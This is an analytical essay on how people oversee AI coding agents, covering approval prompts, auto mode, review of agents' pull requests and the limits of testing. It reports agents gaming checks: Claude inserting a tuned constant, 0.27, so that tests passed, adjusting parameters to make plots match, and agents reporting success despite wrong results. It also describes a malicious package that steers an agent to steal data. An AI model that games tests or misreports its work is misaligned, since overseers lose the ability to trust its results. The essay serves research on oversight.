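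One reason for caution about these results is that Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results supported a decision it was announcing. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and a developer may well look harder at a command to delete their own database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic gives no figures from this experiment for harmless commands, so readers can't tell how often the testers or auto mode would have blocked something useful.

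Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of coding agents, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists attacks through planted instructions.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, which ran from 0 to 10, a 7 meant damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from its database.

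Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. In auto mode, 2.4% did.

These were real users with their own work at stake, which answers one objection to the experiment. But flagged sessions aren't a random sample, and the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which caused serious harm, and the systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. The systems might flag more auto mode sessions because those sessions tend to run longer. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged.

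Users also chose their own mode, which could bias the comparison. Manual approval would look more dangerous than it is if people who worked on live systems tended to keep it, and safer than it is if the most careful users did.

Manual approval also doesn't mean that a person saw every command. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow any Python program. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from actions that ran without a prompt. The comparison can still help a team choose between the two modes as people actually use them, but it is weaker evidence of how well people judge the requests they see.

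### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. A general reluctance to say no can't easily explain both figures.

Users may reject plans more often than commands simply because plans need changing more often, so the gap in rejection rates doesn't show that they review plans more accurately. Still, it suggests that how well people review depends on what they are asked. A plan comes before the work starts and is mostly in ordinary language. The user has to decide whether it matches what they want, which they know better than anyone else. A permission prompt comes in the middle of the work and shows a command whose effects the user has to predict.

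An approval prompt may not give a person enough information to catch what automated checks miss. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. Willison describes a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before it runs the tests. The download command would steal the user's data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and a person who saw only the command would have little reason to refuse it either.

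Developers' accounts fit this explanation. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. Developers seem better at noticing when an agent is doing the wrong thing than when it is doing something dangerous, or at least they have more chances to.

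People can approve plans carelessly too. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten people who work in software. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them straight through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the code later or could undo it. One of the five estimated that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. *Waypoint* also cites an earlier system in which engineers approved 82% of the plans, so Claude Code's 39% rejection rate isn't typical of every product.

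Laying out a plan differently may help approvers. Felder and colleagues built a tool that lists a plan's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria separately and lets the developer comment on each. In a trial with 16 developers, people using the tool directed more of their corrections at how the software should behave and how to test it. They also took longer, and the trial didn't measure whether they caught more mistakes.

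### Easier questions for the approver

People might decide much better if prompts were readable and a model had already removed the harmless ones. Yan (2026) tested something close to this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

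| How the system handled permission | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model passed the doubtful actions to the person | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who approved every action did far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Plain language may have helped. More than a third of the prompts also involved overreach, which gave participants frequent reasons to pay attention, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session.

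The second group is the most relevant to escalation. The model allowed eight actions itself and passed the other ten to participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the first group, but still approved those seven actions 46% of the time.

Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach that those rules sent back to them. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision between allowing an action and blocking it.

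Not all these approvals were mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't require it, and some of the 88% of the first group who let the assistant phone the airport may have been happy for it to do so. No real money or data was at stake, so the results are better evidence about how people respond to prompts than about how much harm would follow.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

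Developers who read code carefully may not read approval prompts carefully. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

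About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review more closely. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical harm also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

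People reported these habits themselves, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it is also reasonable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another study of people who work in software, found that some skipped the review when short of time. It suggests that approval prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

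### Defects that pass the tests

People are more useful when automated checks have missed a mistake, because they can compare the code with what it was supposed to do. In the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automated checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

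Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most people did try to check the work:

| What the participant did | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
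| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check.)

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Many participants made more general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, which wouldn't necessarily reveal it. Some who did produce revealing evidence didn't realise what it meant.

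Skill and attention both seem to matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people. The overall rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions did. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence that attention fades after a single success.

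The 39% catch rate is much better than the 5% for dangerous commands that auto mode missed, although the two tasks are very different. Reviewing also took much more effort. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Few people could spend that much time on every permission prompt, but a team could spend it on a few important changes. However, these were small tasks with planted defects, and a large change to an unfamiliar project could be much harder to review.

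### How people review agents' pull requests

Many of the changes that AI agents propose on GitHub show no sign of human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% showed some human participation.

This doesn't show that people neglect agents' work in particular. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. But ordinary review comments made up only 66% of human comments on agents' code, compared with 94% on people's code. Most of the other comments on agents' code were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed check.

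Some review also leaves no trace. A maintainer may read a change and merge it without a comment, and the person who ran the agent may have studied the code before submitting it. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), submitters merged their own work in 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human ones. Even if these submitters read everything, many of the changes may not have been read by anyone else.

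Reviewers also become more lenient toward agents' pull requests as they review more of them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests during the first seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over that period, so a general rise in leniency doesn't explain the results.

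Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality. Agents improved during 2025, and a reviewer who has seen good work from one can sensibly approve more of it with fewer comments. The evidence from the comments is mixed. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed up on the same data in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* and found no clear decline in how specific or constructive the comments were. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of discussion over AI-generated code than over human-written code, which doesn't look like rubber-stamping.

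If lenient reviews were letting defects through, agents' changes should need repairs more often. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human ones. But *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found no such excess. Developers there opened more bug fixes in the week after an AI-written change, but their other work increased in proportion. This study couldn't separate fixes to the earlier change from unrelated ones, so it is only weak evidence that the reviews were adequate.

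### Reviewing production changes yourself

Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, but the company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The advice makes sense if the reviewer expects a serious decision, knows the system and has time to think. A shop owner who gets one well-documented request to run a migration is in a much better position than a tester looking at a fifty-first prompt. But Anthropic's experiment didn't test reviewers in that position, so its results don't show how many bad migrations the owner would stop.

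### A trial in developers' own repositories

To settle the question, researchers who don't sell a coding agent would need to study developers doing their normal work in their own repositories. The developers would agree in advance to receive a few false approval requests over several weeks, without knowing when. As in Anthropic's experiment, the researchers would change only the displayed text, so no false command could run.

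The researchers would randomly assign developers to four groups to avoid the problem of users choosing their own mode. One group would approve every action, and another would use auto mode alone. A third would use auto mode but have a person approve any action on a short list of serious ones. The fourth would use the same list, but each approval request would include a preview of what the action would change and how to undo it. Wu and colleagues suggest testing whether such previews improve decisions or only increase confidence.

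The false requests should include both dangerous commands and harmless ones that look alarming, since a reviewer who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The researchers should also plant wrong code that passes every test, and remove it before it reaches a release. All of these should be rare, because people may look harder when problems are common. Random timing would help separate the effect of fatigue from differences between fast and slow reviewers. To measure real harm, graders would examine a random sample of all sessions, not only flagged ones, without knowing which arrangement each developer had used.

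The value of having a person review the commands that auto mode allows would be the hardest thing to measure, because few dangerous commands get that far. Detecting an improvement in the person's catch rate from 5% to 15% would take about 140 dangerous commands per group that auto mode had missed. Auto mode misses 11%, so the researchers would have to plant nearly 1,300 commands per group to get that many. They could avoid this by using commands that auto mode missed in earlier tests.

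Developers who know that false requests are coming will probably be more suspicious than usual, so the trial should last long enough for that to wear off. Running it over several weeks of ordinary work would also show whether a tired reviewer's attention recovers by the next morning or keeps declining, which Anthropic couldn't learn from single sessions.

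## What if no test could show a decision wrong?

The researchers who studied human review could tell which approvals were mistakes because they had planted the dangerous commands and faulty code themselves. A team using a coding agent often has no list of known faults to check its approvals against.

People call a decision impossible to test for three different reasons. Nobody may know the right output, the output may be right for a reason that will fail later, or nobody may have decided what the program should do. A better check can often help in the first two cases, but not in the third.

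### When nobody knows the right output

People write some programs to find an answer they don't have. A tester who runs a new climate simulation, for example, has nothing to compare its forecast with. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) calls the difficulty of telling correct output from incorrect the test oracle problem. It quotes Weyuker's observation, from a 1982 paper on "non-testable programs", that nobody would need such a program if they already knew the answer. In other cases the answer is available in principle, but working it out for every test would be impractical.

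One remedy is to have somebody else write a second version and compare the two, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *The Oracle Is the Deliverable*, an essay on checking agents' work, describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program through about a million tests. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. Agents may have the same problem. The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz had Claude, GPT and Gemini check the calculations for a physics paper, and still found a few places where all three had missed terms.

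Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, needs only one version of the program. The tester runs it on two related inputs and checks a relation that must hold between the results. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the example of squaring a number. The square of −7 must equal the square of 7, so a program that returns different results is wrong, even if the tester can't work out either square.

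Barr and colleagues give a slightly harder example, a program that raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to any power. Few people know what *e* to the power of 0.3 is, but multiplying it by *e* to the power of −0.3 must give exactly 1. The table shows the results for a correct program and two faulty ones.

| Program | Result for 0.3 | Result for −0.3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.3499 | 0.7408 | 1.0000 |
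| Uses the shortcut 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 | 1.3450 | 0.7450 | 1.0020 |
| Uses 2 instead of *e* | 1.2311 | 0.8123 | 1.0000 |

The shortcut violates the relation, because the product is 1.0020. The program that uses 2 passes, and more runs wouldn't reveal its error, since powers of 2 satisfy the relation for every input. A violated relation therefore proves that something is wrong, but a program can satisfy the relation and still be wrong.

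In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) measure how much such relations can catch. In the cases they study, a language model turns a description of a planning problem into equations, and a standard program called a solver finds the best plan. If the equations are wrong, the solver returns the best plan for the wrong problem, with no error message.

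Li and Hai check relations that any correct set of equations must satisfy. For example, a larger budget can never make the best plan worse, because the old plan is still affordable. In one case, raising the budget from 200 to 401 worsened the result from 3,540 to 3,890 (lower is better). The equations must therefore be wrong, even though nobody knows the best plan.

These checks raised no false alarms on 326 correct models. An earlier method, which looked for results that barely moved when an input changed a lot, wrongly flagged 54.9% of the same models. When Li and Hai introduced errors, their checks caught 56.1% of the core ones. Li and Hai also proved that such checks cannot detect some errors. The checks miss a wrong limit if it doesn't affect the result in any of the runs, and they often miss a number that is wrong by a constant factor, such as a price in cents that should be in dollars.

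The guarantee against false alarms depends on knowing what each number in the description means. Li and Hai tested the check when a language model had to infer those meanings from the text. They examined every flagged model whose result was still correct and traced only 23.2% of those flags to real defects. A further consistency check removed most of the false alarms caused by misreading the text.

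In the pricing example, the agent can check the discount codes by testing that a valid code never raises the total and that the total doesn't depend on which items a customer adds to the basket first. It can run both tests on thousands of invented orders without knowing the right price for any of them.

Somebody has to think of the relations, and Barr and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to automating the method. A plausible relation can also be false. For example, "two identical items cost twice as much as one" is false if the shop offers free delivery on orders over $50, and an agent that enforced it would break a correct program.

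### When the output is right for the wrong reason

Suppose a shop offers 20% off, and the only test is that a $100 order comes to $80. An agent could pass the test by subtracting $20 from every order. A $50 order would then cost $30 instead of $40.

An experienced programmer would spot this mistake at once, but it can be much harder to see in a specialised program. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) describes supervising Claude Code in spring 2026 as it wrote a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The agent could test its results against CLASS-PT, an established program that already did the calculation, and had to match them to within roughly 1%.

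The work took 12 days and 57 sessions, and Nguyen, a physicist, recorded 15 issues. The agent solved ten alone, usually by comparing intermediate results with the reference until it found the step it had copied wrongly. Nguyen sped up two more by noticing that some numbers were the wrong size, an error that comparing curve shapes had missed. The other three needed Nguyen's judgement.

### Thirty-three sessions in the wrong structure

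After 24 sessions, three of the program's outputs matched the reference. Six others, which describe how clustering depends on direction, were wrong by 8% to 86%. The agent spent the next 33 sessions trying to correct them. It adjusted coefficients, added terms and compared its formulas with the reference line by line, but each change that improved one output made another worse.

The fault was in a choice the agent had made early on. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint ripple in the spacing of galaxies, and the later movement of matter blurs it. The agent had built the program around tables of coefficients calculated in advance, which work only if the blurring is equally strong in every direction. In these six outputs it isn't, because the motion of galaxies towards or away from us adds to it. The correct amount is:

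Σ²(μ) = (1 + *f*(2 + *f*)μ²)σ²ᵥ + *f*²μ²(μ² − 1)σ²_BAO

Here μ is 0 across our line of sight and 1 along it, *f* measures how fast cosmic structures grow, and the two σ² terms come from the theory. Across the line of sight, the formula reduces to σ²ᵥ. Along it, the last term is zero and the rest equals (1 + *f*)²σ²ᵥ. If *f* is 0.7, the result is 2.89 times as large along the line of sight as across it. This result appears in an exponential, which therefore changes with the angle, so no fixed table of coefficients can reproduce it exactly.

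The agent already had the information it needed, because in its first sessions it had found two versions of the calculation in CLASS-PT and reasonably chosen the simpler one. Nguyen later told it that its design might have the wrong structure and asked it to reconsider instead of tuning coefficients. The agent defended the design and went on tuning. It recognised that it needed the other version only when Nguyen mentioned that the blurring depends on direction. It then rebuilt that part of the program in a single session, and the errors fell to about 1 to 2%.

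For this issue, the tests reported large errors throughout, but they couldn't show which decision was causing them, and the agent kept looking among its most recent decisions. Nguyen's statement that all three of the hardest issues escaped the tests therefore isn't quite right for this one.

A log of earlier attempts didn't help either, because each session tried something new. Nguyen now suggests calling in a person after five to ten sessions without steady improvement. That rule would have flagged the problem at about session 30 instead of session 56, though the person would still have needed to know the physics.

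### The constant 0.27

After the redesign, seven of the nine outputs passed, but the other two were still off by 1 to 2% at some scales. The agent added an adjustable number, α, to one term of an existing formula and tried values between 0 and 1. With α at 0.27, every output came within 1% of the reference. The agent committed the change, and all the tests passed.

The number 0.27 doesn't appear in CLASS-PT, and no derivation produces it. The agent had fitted it to the reference results for one set of assumptions about the universe, so the program would have given wrong predictions for any other set.

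Nguyen's written rules had prohibited "fudge factors" from the start. If a test failed by even 0.2%, the agent was supposed to find the bug rather than tune a number until the test passed. The agent treated α as a free parameter in an accepted formula, so it didn't report α as a violation. This is a harder problem than an agent ignoring a rule, because the agent arguably kept to the rule's wording but didn't see that the rule applied.

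Nguyen asked whether the constant α corresponded to anything in the theory or had been copied from the reference, and the agent confirmed that neither was true. Setting α to 0 then pushed errors in other outputs above 1%, which suggested that the constant was hiding a structural fault. The fault was that one part of the calculation still used the blurring that is equal in every direction. The constant had been in the code for about 50 minutes when a three-line correction let all nine outputs pass with no tuned numbers.

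Nguyen recommends running this probe automatically before every commit, by setting each tuned number to an extreme value and repeating the tests. That would be useful but not enough alone, because a legitimate number, such as a sales tax rate for the shop, can also cause errors when set to 0. The probe shows that a number matters, but somebody still has to ask where it came from.

A wider set of tests might have caught the constant too, since Nguyen says it would fail under other assumptions. The project did compare results at several sets of values, but those comparisons weren't what exposed it, and it is unclear why. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a related cosmology project in which the agent tested at a single set of values for a while, which greatly reduced the number of bugs it could find.

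### How far one case goes

This was one project, with one supervisor and models from early 2026. Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so we can't tell from this case how often a supervisor's hunch would have made things worse. The record of who solved what relies partly on Nguyen's memory. Nguyen also didn't test whether pointing the agent to the right part of CLASS-PT, without mentioning any physics, would have worked as well as naming the concept.

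Nguyen concludes that how the agent was supervised mattered more than the model's capability. The case gives good reason to think that supervision mattered, but not that it mattered more than capability, because Nguyen never gave the same work to a stronger or weaker model.

The same behaviour has appeared in other projects. While working on the physics paper, Schwartz found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match. It had also left out a source of uncertainty as too large and smoothed the curve to make it look better. Claude failed to identify which standard checks to run, but once Schwartz named one, it finished the check in about five minutes. *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents reproduced plausible numbers while departing from the prescribed scientific procedure.

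### When nobody has decided what is wanted

In physics there was a correct formula to find. Many decisions about a product have no equivalent. *Grading*, a chapter of Robert Glaser's online guide to working with agents, gives the example of a support team that wants to answer customers by a promised time and also to help those who can't use the product at all. The team hasn't settled which goal comes first when they conflict. An agent builds two versions of its dashboard:

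| Version | Which case comes first | A routine question due in 20 minutes | A new outage affecting several customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The one closest to its promised reply time | Staff answer it on time | Waits |
| B | The one causing the most disruption | May miss its promised time | Staff deal with it at once |

Both versions pass the style and architecture checks, and tests confirm that each follows its own rule. The team could write a test that requires the outage to come first, and version A would fail it. But whoever wrote that test would be making the team's decision, and the result would look like a technical failure.

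A reviewer can still help. Glaser imagines one pointing out that in version A, several reports of the same outage could get stuck behind routine questions, while in version B, a steady stream of new incidents could leave older requests waiting forever. The reviewer suggests grouping related reports and making overdue promises visible. The team could then try both versions with support staff, which might change what the team wants. Once the team settles on a rule, tests can check that the code follows it.

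An agent that built only one version would probably not mention that other versions were possible. According to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), when a prompt leaves the framing of a problem open, coding agents mostly adopt one and don't flag it as a choice.

### Two discount codes and a future tax

Decision (d), whether a customer may combine two codes, is a choice of this kind. Metamorphic testing can't settle it, because all three possible policies pass the same checks. They charge $80, $72 or $70 for the same $100 order, but under each of them a valid code never raises the total and rearranging the items in the basket doesn't change it.

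If the agent guesses and then writes a test for its guess, it makes the problem worse. A later agent that finds a test requiring a total of $80 will assume that the owner chose that total. Later work will also have to pass the test, so any agent that implements the owner's real policy will fail it.

The agent can still help the owner choose by working out what each policy would cost. If 200 customers a month placed that $100 order, the shop would give away $4,000 a month under the $80 policy, $5,600 under the $72 policy and $6,000 under the $70 policy. These figures aren't enough to decide on, because larger discounts may bring in more customers, but they are more useful to the owner than three descriptions of the arithmetic.

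Decision (e), whether the new structure can handle later tax rules, can be only partly tested. Nobody knows exactly which rules the shop will face, and the owner may not have decided where to sell. But the agent can test the structure against a tax rule that is likely to come up.

Suppose books are untaxed, toys carry a 20% tax, and the shop is taking 20% off everything. Two customers place orders:

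| Order | Books after discount | Toys after discount | Total before tax | Correct tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 of books, $40 of toys | $48 | $32 | $80 | $6.40 |
| $20 of books, $80 of toys | $16 | $64 | $80 | $12.80 |

If the program keeps only the total after the discount, it has $80 in both cases and can't work out either tax, because it has discarded information the rule needs. If the first order were the only test, an agent could still pass by charging 8% of the total, or $6.40. That 8% would be the shop's equivalent of 0.27, and testing the second order would show that it was wrong.

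A programmer could therefore agree on how many files the agent may change, then have it add this tax rule to a throwaway copy of the code. If the limit is two files and the agent has to change ten, the structure has failed the trial. Agents make such trials quick enough to run before the team commits to a design. Passing one trial shows only that the structure can handle that rule, so the owner still has to say which countries come next, and a programmer has to judge which other rules are worth trying.

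### Turning judgement into checks

Once a person has made a judgement, the team may be able to turn it into a check so that nobody has to make it again. People who want to settle as many decisions as possible with checks can reasonably see this as the answer to cases like Nguyen's. Over time, fewer and fewer decisions would need a person.

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt to work this way. Over 12 weeks, one of its authors, a software engineering professor, used Claude to build a system that makes slides and documents accessible to people with disabilities. The professor wrote 88 field notes and read almost none of the code. The project produced 420,000 lines of production code and about 2.75 times as many lines (1.16 million) of tests, automatic checks, documentation and tools.

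Of the 88 notes, 35 were mainly about checks that detect a kind of failure and 20 about changes to the architecture that made a kind of failure impossible. One problem shows how the process worked:

1. *The failure.* The system had rules about which components could depend on which others. As agents added code, those boundaries eroded.
2. *A check by agents.* The professor wrote the rules down as instructions for an "audit crew" of agents that inspected the code. When the project outgrew what one agent could read at once, the professor divided it into zones. The audits were expensive and their results varied from run to run, and the boundaries kept eroding.
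3. *The judgement.* The professor concluded that better auditors weren't the answer. The architecture existed, but nothing recorded it in a form that a program could use.
4. *The rule.* The professor created a catalogue that listed, for each zone, its folders, the type of boundary around it and the checks that applied. Ordinary programs then replaced the audit crew, one zone at a time.

Agents often broke rules they didn't know about and then wasted time on repairs. So the professor later also had a program look up the catalogue's rules for the files an agent was about to edit and add them to the agent's instructions.

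This is good evidence that a team can turn a judgement about architecture into an automatic check. In the pricing example, a programmer could decide that only one module may calculate prices, and a program could reject any change that calculates them elsewhere. The check would protect much of decision (e) from later agents, though it wouldn't show that the programmer had chosen the right structure.

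The study is weaker evidence that the software was good, because it had no comparison project and the person who built the system also led the analysis. That person had 16 years of experience and the authority to change anything in the project. Davis and colleagues expect worse results where engineers can only request changes from another team.

### Failures nobody has seen yet

A sceptic can reply that each new rule covers only failures that somebody has already seen. Davis and colleagues largely agree, and describe the process as endless because faster work keeps exposing new kinds of failure. The professor ended up with 14 overlapping safeguards against one group of frequent failures, in how a coordinating agent handed work to others. When the professor applied the lessons to two later projects, of 50,000 and 36,000 lines, early progress was faster but new kinds of failure still appeared.

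*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) similarly concludes that a team must keep updating AGENTS.md as new failures appear. It also found that an agent asked to implement a published model tends to copy the publication's errors. A rule that requires the agent to follow its source would make this worse.

The reply is a little too strong, because a good rule covers more than the failure that prompted it. The catalogue of zones can block thousands of forbidden dependencies that no agent has yet tried to create. Similarly, a team could require every new number in its code to cite a formula, a law or a decision. That rule would have covered two otherwise unrelated numbers, the 0.27 in the cosmology program and the 8% in the shop's. The wording matters because a program can detect a missing citation, whereas "no fudge factors"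 left the agent to decide what counted as a fudge factor.

A more serious difficulty is that the process starts only when somebody notices a failure. In the accessibility project, some documents passed the standard accessibility checkers but lost part of their meaning. The professor learned of this because users reported it, and the project then built stricter checks of its own. Nguyen's constant would also have been accepted if nobody had asked what it meant.

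### Would a stronger model ask?

Nguyen leaves open whether more capable agents would ask the missing question without help. There is a small sign that they might. Davis and colleagues mention that Claude didn't suggest new safeguards at first, but began to offer plausible ones as the project accumulated examples. Claude may only have been imitating what the professor had already done, though that would still be useful for familiar kinds of failure.

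*The Oracle Is the Deliverable* argues that stronger models will make the problem worse, because a more capable agent that aims to pass a set of checks will find the gaps in them faster and hide them better. This follows if the agent really is trying to pass the checks. But a stronger model may also understand the purpose of the task better, and the essay has no measurements showing which effect is larger.

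Recent tests suggest that current models still rarely question their own earlier work. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to a program in stages, and they failed to notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. Cuadron and Gupta also found that agents seldom repaired old mistakes. Both studies covered errors that hidden tests could detect, which should be easier to notice than a meaningless constant.

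Stronger models get further before they fail. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) had agents set up simulations of flowing air and liquids. Weaker models often failed before the simulation had properly started. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol failed eight times in total, always after the simulation was running. In 18 failed runs across all the models, the agent reported success despite a wrong setting or an incomplete export. The agents had checked the number of rows and the shape of the files, which can reveal a missing file but not a wrong value. It is obvious when a simulation never starts, so the failures that remain as models improve may be harder for people to notice.

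*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether an agent can find a cause that nobody has named. In 49 of its 119 tasks, the agent sees a strange scientific result and has to find the cause. Hidden tests then change the scale, the order of the coordinates or other conditions to catch fixes that work only for the case the agent saw. One task uses two descriptions of the same crystal, which must give the same energy, so the answer can be checked with a metamorphic relation. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, fully solved fewer than half of the 119 tasks.

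Xu and colleagues also removed the scientific explanations from 91 of the tasks but left the code and the symptoms. Well-chosen explanations helped agents, but poorly matched ones led them to settle on the wrong idea. A supervisor who offers a concept, as Nguyen did, can therefore also mislead the agent.

These tasks still give the agent a sign that something is wrong. In Nguyen's case every test had passed. An experiment closer to that case would put constants in working programs, some from a proper source and others adjusted to make the tests pass, and then give the agent an ordinary request involving that code. A model with the ability Nguyen found missing would ask about the adjusted constants unprompted, and about few of the others. Testing each model on about 80 adjusted constants would be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 40% in the share it asked about.

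For the long search in the wrong structure, Nguyen proposes giving each stuck agent one of three kinds of help: general advice to reconsider, a concept from physics, or a pointer to the relevant code. A group given no help would show whether newer models can abandon the wrong structure on their own.

Neither experiment would cover a decision like (d), which has no right answer until the owner chooses one. Because the owner could choose any of the three totals, researchers would have to score whether the agent pointed out the choice and left it open.
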